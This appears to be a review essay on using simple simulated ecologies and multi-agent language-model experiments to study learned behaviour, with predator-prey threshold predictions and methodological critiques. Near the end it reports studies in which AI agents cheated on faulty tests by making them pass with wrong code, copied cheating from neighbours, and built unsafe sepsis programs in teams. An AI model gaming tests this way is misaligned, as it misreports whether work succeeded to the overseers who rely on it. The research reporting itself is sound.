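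A coordinator sees every request at once, but teams sometimes did better. In the budget setting, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator when a lead agent was told to put the most valuable jobs first. In the clinic, extra instructions, mainly not to put urgent patients off, raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3 per cent. The instructions therefore mattered as much as the division into separate agents. The comparison with an ecology is loose, because the budget doesn't regrow and the agents don't starve.

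Copies of the same model can share resources poorly because they make the same choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine Sol agents completed 6.00 of 8 jobs on average. Giving each agent a different number in its prompt raised this to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. The different numbers led otherwise identical agents to make different choices. They didn't help Haiku agents, which all made the same choice in every condition.

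*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) found that groups of language models told to be altruistic sometimes starved in a rich environment because they harvested too little. The classical equations have no counterpart to this restraint, because their predators always eat what they catch.

In *The Energy Society*, by Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), each agent uses energy for every token it generates, and larger models use more. Generating 1,000 tokens uses 30 units for a model of size 4 and 45 for one of size 9. Agents earn energy by answering exam questions and shut down at zero unless another agent donates some. When told to maximise the group's total energy, agents donated to revive others, sometimes shutting down themselves as a result. They rarely chose sabotage when it was available. But the prompt told them to survive and which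 total to maximise, so they donated partly because they were following instructions.

### Playing a part

The main doubt about all these studies is that a model may recognise a familiar story and act out its expected ending. Human writing contains many stories of starving people fighting over food, so a model that attacks its neighbour when food runs out may be continuing such a story and have no tendency to preserve itself in other situations. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) makes the related point that a believable transcript is not evidence of a valid simulation.

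*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) measured how often models recognise an experiment. The researchers gave six recent models the instructions from 576 simulations with language models and asked what each simulation was testing. The models answered correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for older models in a smaller pilot. The six models recognised about 91 per cent of experiments on public goods and shared resources, but only 25 per cent of open-ended agent societies. The paper names Masumori and Ikegami's Sugarscape study as one that models can easily identify.

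A model's ability to recognise an experiment when asked doesn't prove that it thinks about the experiment while acting. But the researchers reran five published experiments with tighter controls, and hiding the purpose often changed the results. In one, agents decided who their friends and enemies were. When the prompt listed everyone's relationships, agents often cited a well-known theory of social balance in their reasoning, and their relationships matched it in 61 per cent of cases. When agents had to infer the relationships from conversation, the figure fell to 34 per cent. In another experiment, on how social networks grow, the original pattern remained under the tighter controls.

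Neutral wording is the simplest control. Masumori and Ikegami replaced "attack and kill" with "attack" and "attack and eliminate" and saw similar behaviour. This suggests that the word "kill" alone does not explain the result, but all three phrases describe a fight. A more neutral prompt would offer an action that transfers all of one numbered unit's energy to another and switches the first one off. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) gives its agents no advice on strategy or cooperation, but they see their own "strength" score, a word that hints at combat.

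Renaming the species would show how much a model relies on what it has read. If Ecosphere's newts and snails had invented names but the same diets, the model could learn the food web only from the results. A much lower score on the first attempt would suggest that the model had relied heavily on the familiar names.

Changing the rules of a familiar story makes for a stronger test because relying on the story then leads to the wrong answer. In another Learn2Play game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. The benchmark also includes games whose characters or layouts change between attempts while the rules stay the same. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when the same version repeated, but by only 2.2 when the details changed. Claude Opus 5 improved by 4.1 and 3.5 points respectively, so it carried more of what it had learned into new versions.

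*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) recommends changing the suspected cause, measuring the effect, and checking that the effect holds across models and wordings. In the Sugarscape world, a researcher could make killing a neighbour yield no energy and state this in the prompt. Agents that attacked for food should then stop, while agents acting out a fight to the death might continue.

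## The case for simple ecologies as testbeds

Unlike a language model, a small network that starts with random connections has not been trained on stories it could imitate. After training, the behaviour of the simulated animal it controls comes from the simulation's rules, the reward and chance. This is a good reason to study learned behaviour in small artificial ecologies, although experiments with such animals have already produced conflicting answers.

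### The argument

The case for simple ecologies as testbeds has five premises: researchers know every rule of the environment, have equations to compare it with, can remove one condition at a time, can repeat runs with little compute, and can count the outcomes. If all five hold, researchers can predict how learning will affect a population and test the prediction.

Researchers know the rules of a simulated ecology, which is a large advantage over fieldwork. Small northern rodents go through regular population cycles, and *Lemming and Vole Cycles* reports that a century of research into predators, food, disease, social behaviour, stress and climate has not settled the cause. In a simulation, every possible cause is in the program. Researchers still have to read the program closely, because defaults can matter as much as deliberate choices. In Atif and Atif's grid experiments, a default for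 choosing between equally valued moves decided which learning method won.

Predator-prey equations give a numerical prediction for animals that mix evenly and never learn. In a simulation, researchers can then make a single change, such as removing the predators' eyesight or replacing a trained policy with random movement. Ecologists in the field can fence out predators, but they can't stop the prey from learning.

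Simulations are easier to repeat than ecological experiments. Mandl and colleagues simulated 2,400 populations each time they tuned their sheep and wolves. The long rotifer experiments took more than ten years to produce about 2,000 days of measurements. Finally, extinction is unambiguous because the program's list of predators is either empty or not, whereas two researchers may disagree about whether a group of animals was cooperating.

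These premises describe what the testbeds make possible, but many experiments have made little use of this, because researchers ran each case once or compared their results with the equations only afterwards.

### A prediction at K = 60

In the running example, the equations predict that the predator and prey populations will settle into a steady balance when the prey's carrying capacity K is between 20 and 60, and will cycle when K is above 60. A strong test would check this prediction in four kinds of simulated animals.

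The researcher would start by simulating animals that mix perfectly, with births, catches and deaths happening at random at the rates in the equations. *The effect of demographic stochasticity on predatory-prey oscillations* describes a simulation of this kind. The populations should start to cycle near K = 60. If they don't, the program has a fault or the simulated world is too small, and the other results would mean little.

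The other three kinds live on a map. One moves at random, one follows a hand-written rule such as "chase the nearest prey" or "flee the nearest predator", and one learns. The random movers show the effect of the map alone, and the rule-followers show the effect of competent hunting and fleeing without learning. Only differences beyond these can be attributed to learning.

Fifteen values of K from 30 to 100, four kinds of animals and 50 random seeds make 3,000 simulations. The learners also need 750 training runs, one for each seed at each K, because a policy that works in one habitat can fail in another.

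The researcher can predict where the learners' threshold should be before seeing any cycles. After training, the researcher freezes the policies, holds the prey at a fixed density by replacing every animal that is eaten, and counts the kills. Repeating this at several densities gives the functional response, and so the attack rate a and the handling time h. If training changes only the attack rate, the thresholds are 2/a for the predators' survival and 6/a for the start of cycles:

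| Measured attack rate | Predators survive above | Populations cycle above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | K = 40 | K = 120 |
| 0.10 | K = 20 | K = 60 |
| 0.15 | K = 13.3 | K = 40 |
| 0.20 | K = 10 | K = 30 |

If the measured attack rate is 0.15 but cycles start only at K = 60, the trained animals must be doing something stabilising that the feeding measurements missed, perhaps spreading out or changing how they hunt when there are many predators.

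The two thresholds also provide a check that doesn't require measuring the attack rate. Dividing the cycling threshold by the survival threshold gives

1 + e/(m h)

which is 3 in the example for any attack rate. If training moves the thresholds to 15 and 45, better hunting is enough to explain the change. If it moves them to 15 and 70, something else has changed as well.

Zheng and colleagues concluded that learning by predators tends to stabilise ecosystems, which conflicts with the equations. The researcher could also use the test to check this conclusion. Separating the effects of each species' learning would also require runs in which only the predators learn and runs in which only the prey do.

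The researcher should write down the predicted thresholds, the definition of a cycle, the number of seeds and the treatment of extinct populations before running anything. Atif and Atif did something similar for coordination between predators, recording twelve predictions with time stamps and scoring the results with a script. Of the eleven predictions they report, the results refuted five, supported three and left three unsupported or only partly supported. For example, they had expected predators slower than their prey to coordinate more, but these predators caught prey together least often. If they hadn't recorded the prediction in advance, they could easily have found a reason to expect the result they got.

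The rotifer experiments by Fussmann and colleagues are the closest precedent in living animals. Even there, one culture near the upper threshold cycled and another stayed steady, so the threshold was not perfectly sharp.

### Cycles that chance produces below the threshold

A practical difficulty with the test is that small populations also oscillate below the Hopf threshold. *The Geometry of Quasi-Cycles* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that these chance-driven swings, called quasi-cycles, grow as the system approaches the threshold.

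The size of the swings in the running example follows from a standard approximation that treats them as small. In a world of S square kilometres, the typical deviation in prey numbers, as a fraction of their average, is

√(60/(S (30/K − 1/2)))/20

With S = 100, about 2,000 prey live there at equilibrium. Their numbers typically deviate from this by 8 per cent at K = 40, 12 per cent at K = 50 and 18 per cent at K = 55, although the equations predict a steady balance at all three. At K = 60, the formula gives infinity and the approximation fails. A researcher who called any large swing a cycle would place the threshold for cycles too low. Increasing the area a hundredfold makes the deviations ten times smaller.

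Wang and colleagues also warn that many models add independent noise to the prey and predator equations, even though a single kill removes a prey animal and may produce a predator. In the running example, this mistake leaves the variance of the prey unchanged but overstates that of the predators by a seventh at K = 40. Simulating each kill avoids the problem.

Pineda-Krch, Blok and colleagues (2007), in *A tale of two cycles*, give two ways to tell quasi-cycles from true limit cycles. One measures how well a population's present size predicts its size a full cycle later. Quasi-cycles lose their regular timing within a few periods, while limit cycles keep it for many. The other is based on how often each population size occurs. The sizes usually follow a bell curve around the equilibrium in quasi-cycles, but not in limit cycles, because there the populations circle the equilibrium and spend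 little time close to it. In tests on stretches of 100 time units, about nine in ten stretches of quasi-cycles fitted a bell curve, and none of the limit cycles did.

Both methods will work poorly just above K = 60, where the limit cycle is still tiny and noise can hide it. The simulations will therefore locate the threshold only within a range. Applying the methods first to the perfectly mixed animals, for which the threshold is known, shows how wide that range is.

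### Different causes, the same curve

Different mechanisms can produce the same pattern, which modellers call equifinality. A model that matches the data may therefore have the wrong mechanism, a point that *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* makes about simulated societies. *A modular modelling framework for hypotheses testing in the simulation of urbanisation* (2015), which concerns the growth of cities, notes that a single process can also produce several patterns.

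This is a serious objection to much of the evidence from learned ecologies, including the cycles that Mandl and colleagues obtained with both evolved and random networks.

Even with well-known animals, field ecologists have difficulty telling from population counts whether predators and prey affect each other. *Predator‐prey feedback in a gyrfalcon‐ptarmigan system?* examines gyrfalcons and the ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, that they hunt. The researchers generated artificial data from a model in which each species affects the other, but standard statistical scores often favoured a model in which the prey affect the predators but not the reverse. They estimated that telling the two models apart fairly reliably takes about 100 data points, or roughly a century of annual counts.

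Longer records are easy to get from a simulation, but they don't always help. Suppose training lowers the attack rate from 0.1 to 0.075. The predators may have become clumsier, or a quarter of the prey may have learned to hide. Both cases have the same equations, so the populations would behave the same way at every K. The threshold test would show that the prey had become harder to catch, but not which of the two changes was responsible.

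Researchers can tell whether prey are hiding or the predator is a poor hunter by observing the animals' behaviour as well as counting them. They can measure how long prey spend out of sight, then remove the hiding places and see whether the attack rate recovers. If the predator were a poor hunter, the rate would stay low.

Ecologists have a broader version of this approach, in which a model has to match several patterns at once. *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) presented it as a general strategy for simulations of individuals. A single summary number is not enough because different parameter settings can give similar numbers with very different underlying structure (*Complementary Characterization of Agent-Based Models via Computational Mechanics and Diffusion Models*, 2025). Matching several patterns rules out more explanations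 but can't prove that only one is left.

### Choosing the result in advance

Critics can also say that researchers adjust the parameters and rewards until they get the behaviour they want. This criticism is partly fair, since Mandl and colleagues openly made Lotka-Volterra cycles their target.

The threshold test avoids part of this problem because it leaves no parameters to tune afterwards. The designer sets r, e and m, and the feeding trials supply a and h. A researcher could still search for parameter values at which the prediction happens to hold, so the test should run on several sets of values chosen beforehand.

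The choice of reward is harder to deal with because no option is neutral. Predators rewarded for each catch may learn to hunt more destructively than predators rewarded for reproducing. The best response is to run both versions. The result doesn't depend on the choice if the threshold moves in the same direction under every plausible reward, but if it moves in opposite directions, the finding is about rewards and not about learning in general.

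### Too few runs

Many of the experiments used between one and five random seeds. If no population dies out in five runs, the true risk of extinction could still be as high as 45 per cent, because populations with that risk would survive all five runs about one time in twenty. With no extinctions in 50 runs, the upper limit falls to 6 per cent.

In principle, this objection is easy to answer with more runs, which need only computing time. But the training has to be repeated as well as the simulations, and 750 training runs with large networks may exceed a small laboratory's computing budget, so some experiments will have to cover fewer values of K.

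### Behaviour that nobody defined

Researchers often call a behaviour emergent without first saying what would count as that behaviour. Atif and Atif show how misleading this can be. In 20 of 24 combinations of learning methods and physical limits, two trained predators on their small grid were both close to the captured prey more often than random predators were. Someone watching a recording would probably take this for teamwork.

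Atif and Atif had required more than that. Their predators had to catch more as a pair than each one's success with a random partner would explain, and also had to catch prey together or attack from opposite sides more often than random predators. The pairs met the first requirement in only 2 of the 24 combinations, and attacked from opposite sides less often than random predators in 21. Atif and Atif point out that two predators that each chase the nearest prey would produce the same pattern.

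A usable definition therefore specifies the behaviour, a way to measure it, and an agent without it for comparison, in addition to the usual check on the reward and the rules. The threshold test doesn't need a definition of teamwork or fear, but it gives no information about them.

### Small networks and large models

A further objection is that animals with small networks on a grid may reveal little about large AI models. The large worlds simulated by Bejjani and colleagues suggest that scale can matter even among simple agents. Atif and Atif expect that their tie-breaking effect may not carry over to neural networks, where exact ties are rare, though poor coverage of possible situations may cause problems there too.

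Defenders can reply that some lessons from simple ecologies are about how to test agents and don't depend on the size of the network. Random baselines, separate training runs and definitions fixed in advance are just as useful in experiments with large models. Simple ecologies can also show that a mechanism is possible. For example, the predator that learned to spare its last prey did so without any direct reward for restraint.

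Neither reply shows that a large model would behave the same way. Besides being larger than grid animals, these models follow written instructions and start with behaviour learned in earlier training. A grid result is a reason to look for the same effect in a large model, but only an experiment on that model can confirm it.

### Experiments on groups of frontier agents

Researchers can also study groups of the most capable models directly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The agents were told not to trick the tests and to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

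Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of other agents who cheated rose to 30 per cent after three further rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent, and to 12 per cent when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for those without one.

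No agent copied the cheat on a second problem, which accounts for a third of the observations, so how far the cheat spread depended heavily on the task. The network experiment also has far fewer independent results than its reported total of 9,167 agents. Vaid counted each agent once per round, so there were about 2,300 agents, and those in the same network influenced one another. For measuring how far cheating spreads, the sample size is closer to 12, the number of networks.

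The experiments on smaller groups are stronger evidence of cause and effect because Vaid changed one detail at a time. Agents in teams cheated more than agents working alone, even before any teammate had cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated when it was removed. Simple ecologies are therefore not the only testbeds where conditions can be removed one at a time.

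*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. The researchers ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times and compared how many cases the programs caught.

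With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, programs built by teams caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than programs built by one agent. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A model's gap on one task was therefore a poor guide to its gap on the other.

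Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team tested the complete program less often and were less likely to fix problems outside their own part. When the researchers controlled for these behaviours, the average gap between teams and single agents shrank from 24 points to 4. The explanation is plausible, but the model that labelled the behaviours knew each run's final result. This may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The same behaviours explained much less on the news task. Putting one agent in charge of safety and giving the team a written safety specification was the most reliable fix, and its success is better evidence for the explanation.

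### What only one of the methods can show

Direct experiments show what current models do and which remedies work on them. A grid simulation could not have shown that one sentence about acceptance leads agents to cheat, or that a designated safety lead helps a team, because simulated animals don't read instructions. But these results apply to particular models. Vaid found that Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where a teammate's accepted cheat was visible, but used a single OpenAI model for most of the other experiments. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

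Simple ecologies make it easier to trace behaviour back to training. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain why some models cheated less, but the experiments used models that were already trained, so they couldn't test this. With grid animals, a researcher can change the reward, train again from random connections and compare the results. Researchers can also check a result from the ecologies, such as a threshold at K = 45, against the value the equations predict. No theory predicted what share of agents with a cheating neighbour would cheat, so the observed 44 per cent can't be checked in this way.

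Ecologies can also show what a behaviour does to a population over many generations. Vaid's networks ran for five rounds, and no agent could die or multiply, so they can't show whether a group of cheats would grow or destroy itself. In a simulation with births and deaths, a strategy that helps an individual can spread until it ruins the food supply for the whole population.

In principle, the threshold test could include language models as a fifth kind of animal. At K = 60, a world of 100 square kilometres holds about 2,000 prey and 1,300 predators, so a run of 1,000 steps would need more than three million decisions. Repeating that at 15 values of K with 50 seeds would need about 2.5 billion, and at that scale repeating runs would take a lot of computation. It would take much less to have the model write one rule for each species, which ordinary code would then follow. That would test how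 well the model plans for a population, but not how it behaves as one animal among thousands.
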